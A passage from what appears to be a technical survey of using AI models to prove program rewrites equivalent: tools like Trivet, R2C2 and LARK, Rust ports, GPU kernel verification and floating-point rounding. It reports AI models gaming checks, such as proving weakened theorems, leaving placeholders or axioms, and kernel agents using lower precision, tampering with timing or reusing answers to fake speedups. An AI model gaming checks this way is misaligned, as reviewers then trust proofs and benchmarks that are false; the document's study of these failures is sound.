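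| Model | Correct verdicts, new symbols | Correct verdicts, reversed conditions | Accepted proofs, new symbols | Accepted proofs, reversed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 80% | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91% | 66% | 45% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98% | 96% | 39% | 41% |

All the pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have gotten every verdict right. In 377 of the 1,000 cases, a model gave the right verdict but failed to produce an acceptable proof on its first attempt.

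Opus correctly concluded that one pair of programs was equivalent, but its argument was wrong. Both programs process a row of pixels and reset two variables, x and y, to zero for each pixel. The source resets them at the end of a pixel, and the target at the start of the next one. Opus claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs at the start of every pass of the outer loop, but in a sample run they were 0 and 0 in the source and 5 and 0 in the target at the start of the second pass. In its formal proof, Opus replaced this claim with an invariant that has separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last pixel. Software could check that invariant, but a person reading the explanation might well have missed the error.

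Models also make mistakes when checking their own proofs. When Wang and colleagues showed them individual steps from those proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 steps that an SMT solver had refuted. Feedback from the checking software was much more useful, raising the overall share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to 79.7% and Opus's share from 54.5% to 97.5%.

An accepted proof in this study is weaker than one in Lean or Rocq because the models could leave steps as assumptions for the solver to check, and the solver checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations. Of Luna's 81 accepted first attempts, 38 left the entire argument to the solver.

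### Four conditions for accepting a proof

A proof assistant checks every step of a finished proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed. A model can therefore generate a proof that may be wrong, then use the error messages to try again.

But a file that the proof checker accepts may not prove what the reviewer wanted. Suppose a model has to prove that x × 2 / 2 equals x for every 8-bit number x, with multiplication that wraps. This is false for x = 200, but the model could still produce a file that Lean accepts. Trivet, the tool that Liao and colleagues built to validate LLVM rewrites with Lean, prevents this with four conditions:

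1. The proof checker accepts the finished proof. This rules out invalid steps, such as canceling the 2s without showing that the doubling never wraps.
2. The proof has no placeholders. Lean lets people write `sorry` where a step is missing so that they can work on the rest first, and it responds only with a warning. Without this condition, the whole proof could be a single `sorry`.
3. The proof uses only standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A model could add an axiom saying that doubling an 8-bit number never wraps, and the theorem would follow.
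4. The definitions of the source and target and the statement of the theorem are unchanged. Otherwise, the model could restrict the theorem to x below 128, or redefine the target as x × 2 / 2, and prove that instead.

Trivet also instructs the model not to change the theorem, but a reviewer should rely on the check afterward, because models sometimes prove the wrong thing. In 46 of the 1,000 first attempts that Wang and colleagues collected, the proof's conclusion was not the required one. Trivet does allow some harmless changes. The model may add intermediate results, which the proof checker also checks, and raise the limits on how long Lean may work on a step.

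R2C2, the tool that Kim and colleagues built to compare C programs with Rust translations, applies similar conditions in Rocq. Its agent can edit only its own proof files, and the tool rejects a proof that adds axioms or leaves gaps. But R2C2 relies on eight axioms, all from the libraries it uses.

The proof checker could contain a bug, and a model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to stumble on one than a person is. Running a second, independently written checker on the same proof reduces this risk. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between such checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. A second checker doesn't help if the original theorem was the wrong one, so a person still has to read the theorem.

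### Proofs that hold at every width

Trivet gives the model only the hard parts of a proof. An ordinary program first writes the theorem and an outline of its proof in Lean. It lists the operations that could cause undefined behavior or produce poison, and handles the cases where the source itself does so. It leaves gaps for the rest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fills them in. At the same time, the model makes up to five attempts to find a counterexample. Trivet reports whichever result Lean accepts first.

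Without the outline, the model had to write everything itself, and it proved 47 of the 60 valid loop-free rewrites at an average cost of $13.23. With the outline, it proved all 60, and the same 47 cost an average of $1.47.

Trivet proved every valid rewrite in its test set. Alive2 had a two-hour limit for each of the 30 that had fixed integer widths and no loops, and it timed out on 10. Liao and colleagues had picked 15 of these 30 because Alive2 could prove them within ten seconds, and the other 15 because it could not.

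| Valid rewrites | Alive2 | Trivet |
|---|---|---|
| 15 that are easy for Alive2 | 15 proved, each in under 1 second | 15 proved, median 463 seconds |
| 15 that are hard for Alive2 | 5 proved, median 941 seconds | 15 proved, median 492 seconds |

Alive2's total of 20 out of 30 therefore reflects how the team chose the rewrites and is not a typical success rate. In practice, it makes sense to run the solver first, since it takes almost no time on easy cases, and give the model the cases it can't settle.

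One of the hard cases replaces the test "(x / y) × y ≤ x" with "true." Division discards the remainder, so multiplying by y again never gives more than x. A person can see this at once, but Alive2 found no answer for 32-bit numbers in two hours. Trivet proved the rewrite in 339 seconds because the model could use the algebra directly.

Trivet can also treat the width as a variable, which is useful because a proof at 8 bits may not hold at 64. It proved 30 loop-free rewrites for every width that meets the rewrite's conditions, with a median time of 614 seconds. It also refuted all 30 invalid versions, in about a minute each, by finding a width where each one fails.

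### Repeated subtraction and a single division

The test set also included 14 valid rewrites that replace a loop with code that has none. In one of them, the source takes three unsigned 64-bit numbers, n, a and b. It divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result:

```
source:  x = n / a;  q = 0;
         while (x >= b) { x = x - b;  q = q + 1; }
         return q;
target:  return n / (a * b);
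```

For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the source starts with x = 33. It subtracts 4 eight times, which leaves 1, and returns 8. The target computes 100 / 12, which is also 8. The source also includes an assumption that a × b is not zero and doesn't overflow.

The model has to find an invariant that connects the loop's variables to the target's answer. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, it chose

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋.

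Here q is the number of subtractions already done, and ⌊x / b⌋ is the number still to come. In the example, the two start at 0 and 8, then become 1 and 7, and end at 8 and 0. The proof has four parts:

1. The target has no undefined behavior. It could fail only if a × b overflowed or were zero, and the promise in the source rules out both.
2. The invariant holds at the start, when q = 0 and x = ⌊n / a⌋. Dividing by a and then by b, rounding down each time, gives the same result as dividing once by a × b.
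3. Each pass preserves the invariant. If x is at least b, subtracting b lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by exactly 1, while q goes up by 1, so the sum stays the same. The sum is below 2^64, so q never wraps.
4. The loop ends when x is less than b. Then ⌊x / b⌋ is 0, and the invariant says that q equals the target's answer.

With a = b = 1 and the largest possible n, the loop would run about 1.8 × 10^19 times. That is too many iterations for any bounded check, but this proof covers every input.

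In the one case Trivet left unresolved, the source starts at 0 and adds x to the total n times, and the target returns x × n. These are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but they differ when n is 0 and x is poison. The source's loop never runs, so it returns 0, while the target multiplies poison by 0 and returns poison. The model used up its five tries without finding this input.

So far, Trivet works only on integers, not on memory or floating-point numbers. It accepts loops only when the source has one simple loop and the target has none, so it could not check the array-halving loop from earlier.

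### Proving that a Rust port does what the C program did

R2C2 covers much more of what real programs contain, including arrays, strings and loops on both sides. One of its examples checks whether a list contains a duplicate. The C program copies the list into a local array, sorts the copy and compares neighboring elements. The Rust version copies the list into a `Vec`, sorts that and looks for equal neighbors with Rust's own iteration functions. The proof follows the two programs side by side:

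- Both start with the same list, so both copies contain that list.
- Each language's sort function has a specification, which says that the result contains the same elements in order. Both copies therefore still match after sorting, and the proof doesn't need to know which sorting algorithm either library uses.
- In the loops, the invariant is that both programs are about to compare the same two neighbors. After each comparison, they either both stop with the same answer or both move on to the next pair.

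Kim and colleagues proved the parts common to all translations in advance, so the AI agent writes only the part about the two programs at hand.

Another agent decides which C arguments correspond to which Rust arguments. In the duplicate checker, for example, a pointer and a length in C become a single argument in Rust. This mapping becomes part of the theorem, so a reviewer should check it. If the agent swapped two arguments of the same type, the proof could compare the two functions on mismatched inputs.

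The team tested R2C2 on 519 C programs that GPT-6 Sol had translated into Rust. Most were short algorithms, and the average length was 13 lines. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct. It failed on seven because of unsupported features and produced counterexamples for the other 26, but only three of the counterexamples revealed wrong translations.

Checks took 23 minutes on average, and half took 13 minutes or less. A program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. The choice of model mattered mainly for hard programs. On seven of these, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 193 minutes and $27, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 150 minutes and $156. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest price per token, but it averaged $41 and failed to finish one of the seven.

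Two existing tools did much worse on the same translations. VERT, which combines random tests with a bounded check, approved 158, and RustAssure, which explores a limited number of paths through each program, approved 147. VERT also reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none was genuine. In 65 of these cases, it used inputs that no caller should provide, such as an array with the wrong length. In another 32, it required strict equality where refinement was enough.

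### A string of 4,294,967,299 characters

One of the three wrong translations fails only on extremely long strings. The C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer. If the string has 2^32 + 3 characters, only the low 32 bits of the length fit, so the program treats the length as 3. It creates an array with four elements, reads the first three characters and continues normally.

The Rust version truncates the length in the same way and also creates a four-element array. But its loop goes through the characters of the string instead of stopping at the stored length. At the fourth character it tries to write past the end of the array, and Rust stops the program.

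No ordinary test suite would include a string longer than 4 GB. Many users will never encounter one and could exclude such strings with a precondition. But if a program accepts files from untrusted sources, an attacker could exploit this difference to crash the new version with an input that did not crash the old one.

The other two wrong translations differ from the source only when the computer runs out of memory. The C function then returns a null pointer, while the Rust program stops. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many people would consider these translations correct, and suggest that R2C2 could assume that memory never runs out.

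### Why 23 of the counterexamples were false alarms

The 23 false alarms arose because R2C2 compares the compiled versions of the programs. If both compilers are correct, then

Beh(Rust binary) ⊆ Beh(Rust IR) ⊆ Beh(C IR) ⊆ Beh(C source).

R2C2 proves the middle inclusion, and the three inclusions together show that the Rust binary refines the C source. But the C source may allow more behavior than its IR does, so the middle inclusion can fail even when the translation is correct.

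Signed integer overflow caused 20 of the false alarms. One program creates a table with `sum + 1` columns. If `sum` is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit number, adding 1 is undefined behavior in C, so the translation may do anything. In the compiled C program, the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648. Later code treats those bits as positive 2,147,483,648 and creates a table with that many columns. The compiled Rust program extends the same negative number to 64 bits, gets an impossibly large size and stops. The other three false alarms involved reading past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array.

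These translations are correct under the C standard. But a company replacing a program already in production may care more about what its current binary does than about what the standard allows. Some of these alarms may be worth investigating for such a company, because the old program kept running on an input that stops the new one.

### A 312-line image library

Most of the 519 programs are much smaller than anything a company would port, so Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on the C code for QOI, a simple lossless image format. The code has 312 lines and four functions. R2C2 proved the translations of the two main functions correct, taking 12.6 hours for the function that reads an image file and 7.0 hours for the one that writes it.

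These functions open, read and close files, so the proof also has to compare their interactions with the operating system. R2C2 records each file operation in the program's trace and requires the two traces to match. This works for QOI, but it would reject a Rust version that read a file all at once if the C program read it in several pieces, even if both got the same data. R2C2 also leaves out some details of how C handles files, such as buffering.

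At 19.6 hours for 312 lines, an 800,000-line port, the size of GitHub's, would need nearly six years of proof time. Agents could work on many functions at once, so the delay might be acceptable, and models are getting faster and cheaper. Coverage is a harder problem, because large programs use many library functions and language features that R2C2 doesn't yet model. It covers 49 Rust library functions and 25 from C.

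### 180 million lines of proof

A much larger project suggests that the amount of proof required is becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and argues that such work used to take years of expert effort.

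Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proofs, 1,800 times the length of CompCert and its proof. Line counts are a crude measure, since a model may use ten lines where an expert would use one, but only the proof checker has to process them all. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

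These proofs show that programs don't crash, not that two programs are equivalent. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the project's tests. They show that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each test program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They don't show that the output is correct, so an image library that returned a black picture for every file could pass.

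The project does resemble equivalence checking in that neither requires a detailed handwritten specification. Anthropic and Theorem converted existing tests into formal statements automatically, and in an equivalence proof the source program serves as the specification. While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. Similar proofs for both the original code and the rewrite could certify rewrites that replace an entire algorithm, as long as the specification allows only one correct output for each input.

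Proofs that a C program has no memory errors could also make R2C2's results more useful. Undefined behavior in the C program leaves the Rust version unconstrained, and these proofs would rule some of it out. The earlier proof about seL4 did the same for its compiled code. Anthropic's proofs would rule out only part of the undefined behavior because they concern compiled code, where a signed addition that overflows, which is undefined in C, usually wraps around without crashing.

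## Certifying rewrites of the software that AI models run on

AI companies have a strong reason to let AI rewrite the software that trains and runs their models, because even small speedups save a lot of money. But this software is unusually hard to certify, since two correct versions often return slightly different numbers.

Neural networks do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of threads at once. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a GPU and does one piece of the network's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) points out that a few dozen operations account for nearly all of a language model's computation. But engineers keep rewriting the kernels for these operations, because each new generation of GPUs and each new number format needs different code to run fast. A rewrite doesn't change the model's weights,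 and the new kernel should compute the same function as the old one.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind (2025) built on its Gemini models, is an early example of AI optimizing AI. It improved how Gemini divides up a large matrix multiplication, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also achieved a speedup of as much as 32.5% on FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. By the following year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms the agent had optimized were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

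AlphaEvolve relies on an automatic evaluator to judge its rewrites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a person supplies a starting program and the evaluator, and a language model proposes changes. The system compiles and scores each version, then keeps the best of the correct ones as starting points for more changes. This resembles STOKE's random search, except that a language model makes the changes. "Correct" here means only that the evaluator accepted the program. People also checked at least one change. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*.

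Later systems also rely on tests. The agent in *AutoKernel* (2026) edits a kernel, runs five stages of correctness checks, keeps or reverts the edit, and finally tests the whole model. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes KernelSeek, an agent that wrote attention kernels for two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The kernels, one of which is more than 10,000 lines long, are meant to replace the existing one in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The researchers tested many input sizes, because speedups measured on only a few sizes tend to shrink in production. As a precaution, the program used the slow, general kernel that the rewrite had started from for any case the fast code did not cover.

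Tests can also train the model that writes the kernels. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave GPT-5 no reward for a kernel that failed its tests. A kernel that passed earned

1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8)),

where s is its speedup over a standard compiler. Matching the compiler earned 0.55, and running twice as fast earned 0.77. The share of kernels that were correct on the first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. This reward can't distinguish a correct kernel from a wrong one that passes the tests, so the team added code analysis and a second model to look for cheating.

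### Kernels that only look fast

Nearly all of these checks are forms of *differential testing*. The tester runs the new kernel and a trusted one on the same random inputs and accepts the new kernel if the outputs differ by less than a set tolerance. The trusted version usually comes from PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks.

Agents rewarded for speed often find ways to pass without doing the work. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) presents an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. The evaluation system rejected 589 of an agent's submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation, a count that excludes any gaming it missed. The largest group, 259 submissions, calculated with less precise numbers than the problem required. Others interfered with the timing or reused earlier answers.

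Such failures have distorted published results. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, showed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also cites a correction by Lange and colleagues (2025), in which excluding the affected tasks lowered one reported average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) strengthened that benchmark's tests and its speed comparison. The original tests drew every input from between 0 and 1, so a kernel that mishandled negative numbers could still pass. The new tests also use negative inputs, inputs three times as large and inputs a hundred times smaller. For the speed comparison, the team turned on a fast mode of PyTorch that people routinely use. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times,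 so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

Most of that drop came from the fairer speed comparison. The hidden tests affected 11.6% of the problems, but in those they exposed kernels that were wrong, not just slow. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier and had to write each kernel without feedback, so these speedups are a poor guide to what current agents achieve.

### Bugs that more tests would not find

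Vu and Tan examined 2,408 kernels from production-quality software and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. So far, library developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. By Vu and Tan's assessment, a tester with unlimited time to try every possible input would catch only 47 of the 82.

Some of the remaining bugs affect memory that no test inspects. One kernel processes 4,096 numbers at a time and writes 4,096 results even when the output has room for only 64. The first 64 are correct, so the test passes, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Another kernel adds its results to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero, so the result is correct only if the cell already contains zero.

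Six bugs produce errors smaller than the tolerance. One kernel stores r = 1 / √(v + ε), where v is the variance of some data and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It later computes the variance from r as 1/r² + ε instead of 1/r² − ε, so the result is too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001 and the true variance is 0.000001, the kernel returns 0.000021, which is 21 times the true value. The error is 0.00002, far below an absolute tolerance of 0.001. Lowering the tolerance enough to catch this bug would also reject correct kernels that round differently.

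RACER, the tool Vu and Tan built, avoids tolerances by replacing input numbers with variables. It runs both kernels on these variables, so each output becomes a formula. It then uses computer algebra to check whether the two formulas are always equal. In a known bug from vLLM, the reference computes c × x₀ − s × x₁ for one output, while the faulty kernel computes c × x₀ − s × x₂. The outputs differ by s × (x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so RACER reports those values as a counterexample.

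RACER proved 1,698 of the kernels (70.5%) equivalent to a reference, with no sign of a bug. It did not check another 499 because they used features it does not support. Each proof covers only the array sizes and arrangement of threads that RACER checked, so it may not apply when a company runs a model on longer texts or larger batches. Accepting the result also means trusting RACER's own code.

### How LARK proves a kernel correct

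LARK produces a proof that Lean can check, which reduces how much the reviewer has to trust. The theorem is that, for every input x and every starting state of the GPU's memory that contains x, the kernel finishes without a fault and its output equals what the PyTorch reference computes for x. Because the theorem covers every such state, a kernel that relies on a memory cell happening to contain zero can't pass.

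LARK reaches this theorem in four steps:

1. Fix a *machine model* before seeing any kernel. People define in Lean how the GPU's memory and threads work and what each instruction does, and compare the instruction definitions with real hardware on random inputs. An ordinary program then translates each kernel into these definitions. If it meets an instruction it doesn't know, it refuses the kernel.
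2. Prove that threads do not interfere with each other.
3. Divide the kernel into segments that are easier to reason about, and prove that this version does the same as the original.
4. Prove that the segmented version computes the same result as the PyTorch reference.

Interference is easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, a kernel multiplies two large matrices piece by piece. Its threads copy a piece of each matrix into shared memory, multiply them, and then copy the next pieces over the old ones. Before overwriting the old pieces, the threads need a *barrier*, a command that makes every thread wait for the others. A missing barrier is hard to spot among about 300 similar lines, and the kernel may pass every test if the threads happen to finish in the right order on the GPU used for testing.

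The proof divides the run into phases separated by barriers. Write W(j) for the memory locations that thread j writes during a phase and R(k) for those that thread k reads. For any two different threads in the phase, LARK must prove that

W(j) ∩ W(k) = ∅ and W(j) ∩ R(k) = ∅.

If no thread writes to memory that another reads or writes, the order in which they run can't affect the result. LARK can therefore treat the threads as running one after another, instead of checking the enormous number of ways their steps could interleave. This simplification relies on an established theorem that LARK does not prove in Lean.

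The segments are necessary because the translated kernel describes single instructions, while the PyTorch reference describes whole matrices. In the multiplication example, an AI agent turns twelve separate instruction cases into one block that runs four times, inside a loop with sixteen iterations. The proof can then use induction, with an invariant for each loop. If the agent divides the kernel incorrectly, the proof in step 3 fails.

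Agents also write the proofs for step 4, which have to meet much the same conditions as Trivet's.

### What LARK certified, and what it cost

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested LARK on AI-written kernels for 12 single operations and on five *fused* kernels, which combine several operations. The single-operation kernels were in CUDA, NVIDIA's main language for GPU programming; PTX, the lower-level language that CUDA compiles to; and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. They also tested it on ten kernels from popular open-source projects. The table gives the average number of tokens (word fragments) that the model read and wrote for each kernel it certified.

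| Kernels | Model | Certified | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, PTX | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 315 million | 8.1 million |
| Single operations, CUDA | GLM 5.3 | 9 of 12 | 280 million | 6.2 million |
| Single operations, HIP | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 312 million | 7.2 million |
| Fused, PTX | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 107 million | 1.7 million |
| Fused, PTX | GLM 5.3 | 1 of 5 | 72 million | 2.7 million |
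| Simpler production kernels | GLM 5.3 | 4 of 5 | 292 million | 7.3 million |
| More complex production kernels | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 124 million | 1.8 million |

Reading hundreds of millions of tokens to certify a few hundred lines is expensive, but a company needs to prove a kernel only once and may then run it on thousands of GPUs. Opus read about a third as many tokens for the fused kernels as GLM did for the simpler single operations, although the two models have different prices. When a model failed on the AI-written kernels, it had run out of attempts or money, so the failures do not mean that those kernels were wrong.

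To test whether LARK would accept a wrong kernel, the team made 42 versions of certified kernels with one harmful change each, such as a wrong loop limit or a missing barrier. LARK rejected all 42. Eleven failed the translator's checks, ten failed because threads could interfere, 18 computed a different function from the reference, and three would have needed an extra assumption. A sound system should reject every one, but the test was still useful because it could have revealed a mistake in the definitions that made the theorem too weak.

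LARK certified nine of the ten production kernels and rejected the tenth for a data race. That kernel comes from llm.c, a project for training language models in plain C and CUDA, and computes softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. One thread reads a memory cell while another may be writing to it. The race is harmless because the kernel discards the value it read, but the rule about reads and writes applies even to unused values. Certifying this kernel would require removing the unnecessary read.

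The team had to adapt all ten production kernels first. For nine of them, the adaptation changed the kernel's meaning, such as by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, and the theorem applies only to the adapted version. Differences like this can matter for large inputs, as in the Rust port that crashed on a string of more than 4 GB.

LARK also treats memory as unlimited, so it doesn't check whether a kernel writes outside the space allocated to it, and could certify one that writes 4,096 results into room for 64. It doesn't support atomic updates (which let several threads safely change the same memory location), 8-bit numbers, or bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. It also doesn't support the asynchronous copies that many of the fastest kernels for recent NVIDIA GPUs use. As a result, LARK often can't yet handle the kernels that companies most want to optimize.

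### Volta, ProofWright and the tensor-algebra checker

Other tools make different compromises. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) presents Volta as the first equivalence checker for machine-learning kernels. Volta works much like RACER. ProofWright, also from 2025, uses language models to help prove that kernels are safe and match PyTorch. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes a tool that reduces both programs to formulas for the SMT solver Z3.

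| Tool | Reference | What checks equivalence | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Another PTX kernel | Its own algebra procedure | No asynchronous operations |
| ProofWright | PyTorch program | Rocq and VerCors, a program verifier | Only operations that treat each number separately |
| Tensor-algebra checker | Original PyTorch or Triton program | Z3 | No loops |
| RACER | Another kernel | Computer algebra and Z3 | One set of array sizes at a time |
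| LARK | PyTorch program | Lean | No asynchronous operations or atomic updates |

(Triton is a Python-like language for writing GPU kernels.)

Volta is automatic and needs no language model. Its developers proved that their method gives correct answers for the kernels it covers, and checked a key part of that proof in the proof assistant Agda. But Zhang, Nie and colleagues note that its evaluation compared only the first block of threads in each kernel, which is enough only if all blocks behave alike. When Vu and Tan ran Volta on 82 bugs that RACER had found, it detected nine. In 41 cases, it stopped at an instruction it did not support. The comparison favors RACER because it excludes bugs that RACER missed, but it shows how much coverage matters in production code.

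In ProofWright, a language model adds annotations for VerCors, and a person must check that they match the formal specification in Rocq. LARK avoids this manual check by setting its definitions and translation before it receives any kernel.

Taneja and colleagues proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent to their originals and found two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. One kernel contained a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about one hundredth of a typical tolerance. Their tool handles only kernels without loops, but the team says AI systems commonly produce such kernels.

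### Checking how training is divided among GPUs

Even if every kernel is correct, a training run can still go wrong in how it combines them. Large models train on many GPUs at once, following a plan that divides the work. Suppose two GPUs share the sum

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄.

Each GPU computes two of the products and adds them, and then the plan has to add the two partial sums. If it averages them instead, every kernel still computes correctly, but the final answer is half what it should be.

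TrainVerify, a 2025 tool by Lu and colleagues, checks such plans. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), it treats a description of the undivided model as correct and proves that the distributed plan is mathematically equivalent to it. TrainVerify checks one stage at a time and shrinks the arrays in a way that doesn't change whether the two are equivalent. Other tools, including Entangle and Scalify, use e-graphs to compare the sequences of operations in two versions of a model.

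TrainVerify's proofs do not cover the code inside each operation, and LARK's do not cover how GPUs work together. A certificate for a whole training system needs both kinds of proof, and both must define each operation the same way. Dividing a sum between GPUs also changes the order of the additions, which can change the result on a real computer.

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most numbers in AI software in *floating-point* formats, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. Above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, it can no longer represent odd numbers, so 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16. As a result,

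(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0,

but

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic, both expressions equal 1. Most optimized kernels divide long sums among threads, which changes the order of the additions. They therefore don't return exactly the same numbers as the source, so even a good kernel can't be proved exactly equivalent to it.

RACER, Volta and LARK avoid this problem by proving equivalence over the real numbers, as if computers never rounded. Such a proof catches a wrong index or a missing term, but it can also accept a kernel whose rounding errors make it useless. For example, over the real numbers, adding 1,024 ones one at a time is equivalent to adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. In the bfloat16 format, adding in pairs gives exactly 1,024, but adding one at a time never gets past 256. The format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it can't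 represent 257 and rounds 256 + 1 back to 256.

Kernel developers usually avoid this by keeping the running total in a more precise format. But a rewrite can change that format, and a proof over the real numbers won't detect the change. Such a proof therefore also won't detect the most common way of gaming SOL-ExecBench, which is calculating with less precise numbers than required.

Rounding can also change how a model behaves. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by about 9% when only the type and number of GPUs and the batch size changed. With bfloat16, 96.6% of the model's answers diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2% at 32-bit precision. A small rounding difference can change which word the model picks next, which then changes the rest of the answer.

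### What to promise about rounding

The most practical option today is to prove equivalence in exact arithmetic and test the rounding separately. LARK does this and reports the tolerance used in the test alongside the theorem. The proof covers the program's logic, so testing is needed only for rounding errors, overflow and similar problems. The tests still cover only a sample of inputs, and someone has to choose the tolerance.

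Veit proposes writing that choice into a *kernel contract*. A contract has an identifier and states which operation and inputs it covers, what counts as the correct answer, how much error it allows, how to measure that error, and what a typical violation looks like. Veit argues that the tolerance should come from the number format, how strongly the operation magnifies errors, and how much accuracy the application needs. Using an existing kernel's measured error as the limit would be circular, because any less accurate kernel would then fail automatically. This advice is good but hard to follow. In an example, Veit allows a relative error of 0.005 for attention with 8-bit numbers and lists the factors behind this limit, but does not show the calculation.

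Every contract also needs two kernels as test cases, one that satisfies it and one that passes basic tests but violates it. If the measurements don't distinguish the two kernels, they are too weak. Anthropic's migration guide recommends a similar check for test suites.

A proved error bound is a stronger promise because it covers every allowed input. For a sum of n numbers, a standard result holds whatever the order of the additions:

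|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative rounding error in one addition. At 32-bit precision, u is 2^−24. If a kernel adds 4,096 positive numbers, the bound guarantees that the result is within about 0.024% of the exact sum. The source and target can each be off by that much, so they differ by at most twice as much.

When positive and negative numbers cancel out, the bound can become useless. For 10^16, 1 and −10^16 in double precision, where u is 2^−53, it allows an error of about 4.4, although their exact sum is 1. Bounds also tend to grow as one operation feeds into the next, and they often require limits on the inputs. Proving them therefore takes a lot of work, and they may be much larger than the errors that occur in practice. None of the kernel checkers described above proves such a bound.

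The strictest guarantee is that the source and target programs return identical bits. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) prove this in Lean for 32-bit floating-point numbers, under stated assumptions. Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with such proofs for all 30 problems tested. For 22 of them, a separate VerCors check also proved thread safety. This second check is needed because the Lean proof covers a version of the kernel that runs one step at a time.

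Proofs at this level catch differences that proofs over real numbers miss. One kernel returned −0 where PyTorch returns +0, which few users would care about. Another, written by GPT-5.6 Terra, ignored inputs marked "not a number," a value that usually signals a failed calculation. The PyTorch version passed them on, so the rewrite could hide a serious fault during training. The proofs leave functions such as the exponential undefined and assume that both versions use the same implementation of each. That assumption is reasonable on a single GPU but may be false when a company moves to different hardware.

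Requiring identical output also restricts optimization, because the target has to round in the same way as the source. Browne and colleagues did not try to write fast kernels. Even the weaker requirement that a kernel return the same bits every time it runs can slow it down. Veit cites a measurement in which this requirement reduced the throughput of one part of FlashAttention-3 by up to 37.9%, because the threads could no longer add their results in whatever order they finished. A company might accept this slowdown when it needs to reproduce a training run exactly, but probably not for every request from a chatbot user.

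When an agent keeps optimizing the same kernel, differences within the tolerance can also add up, because being "close enough", unlike refinement, is not transitive. If each of ten rewrites changes a result by up to 0.001, the last version may differ from the first by 0.01. The agent should therefore check every new version against the original reference, not the version it just replaced.

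## Reading the verdict: what a certificate assumes and what to do without one

A check of compiled code, a Rust port or a GPU kernel ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. In each case, the reviewer still has work to do before deciding whether to replace the old program.

### Proved: what lies outside the proof

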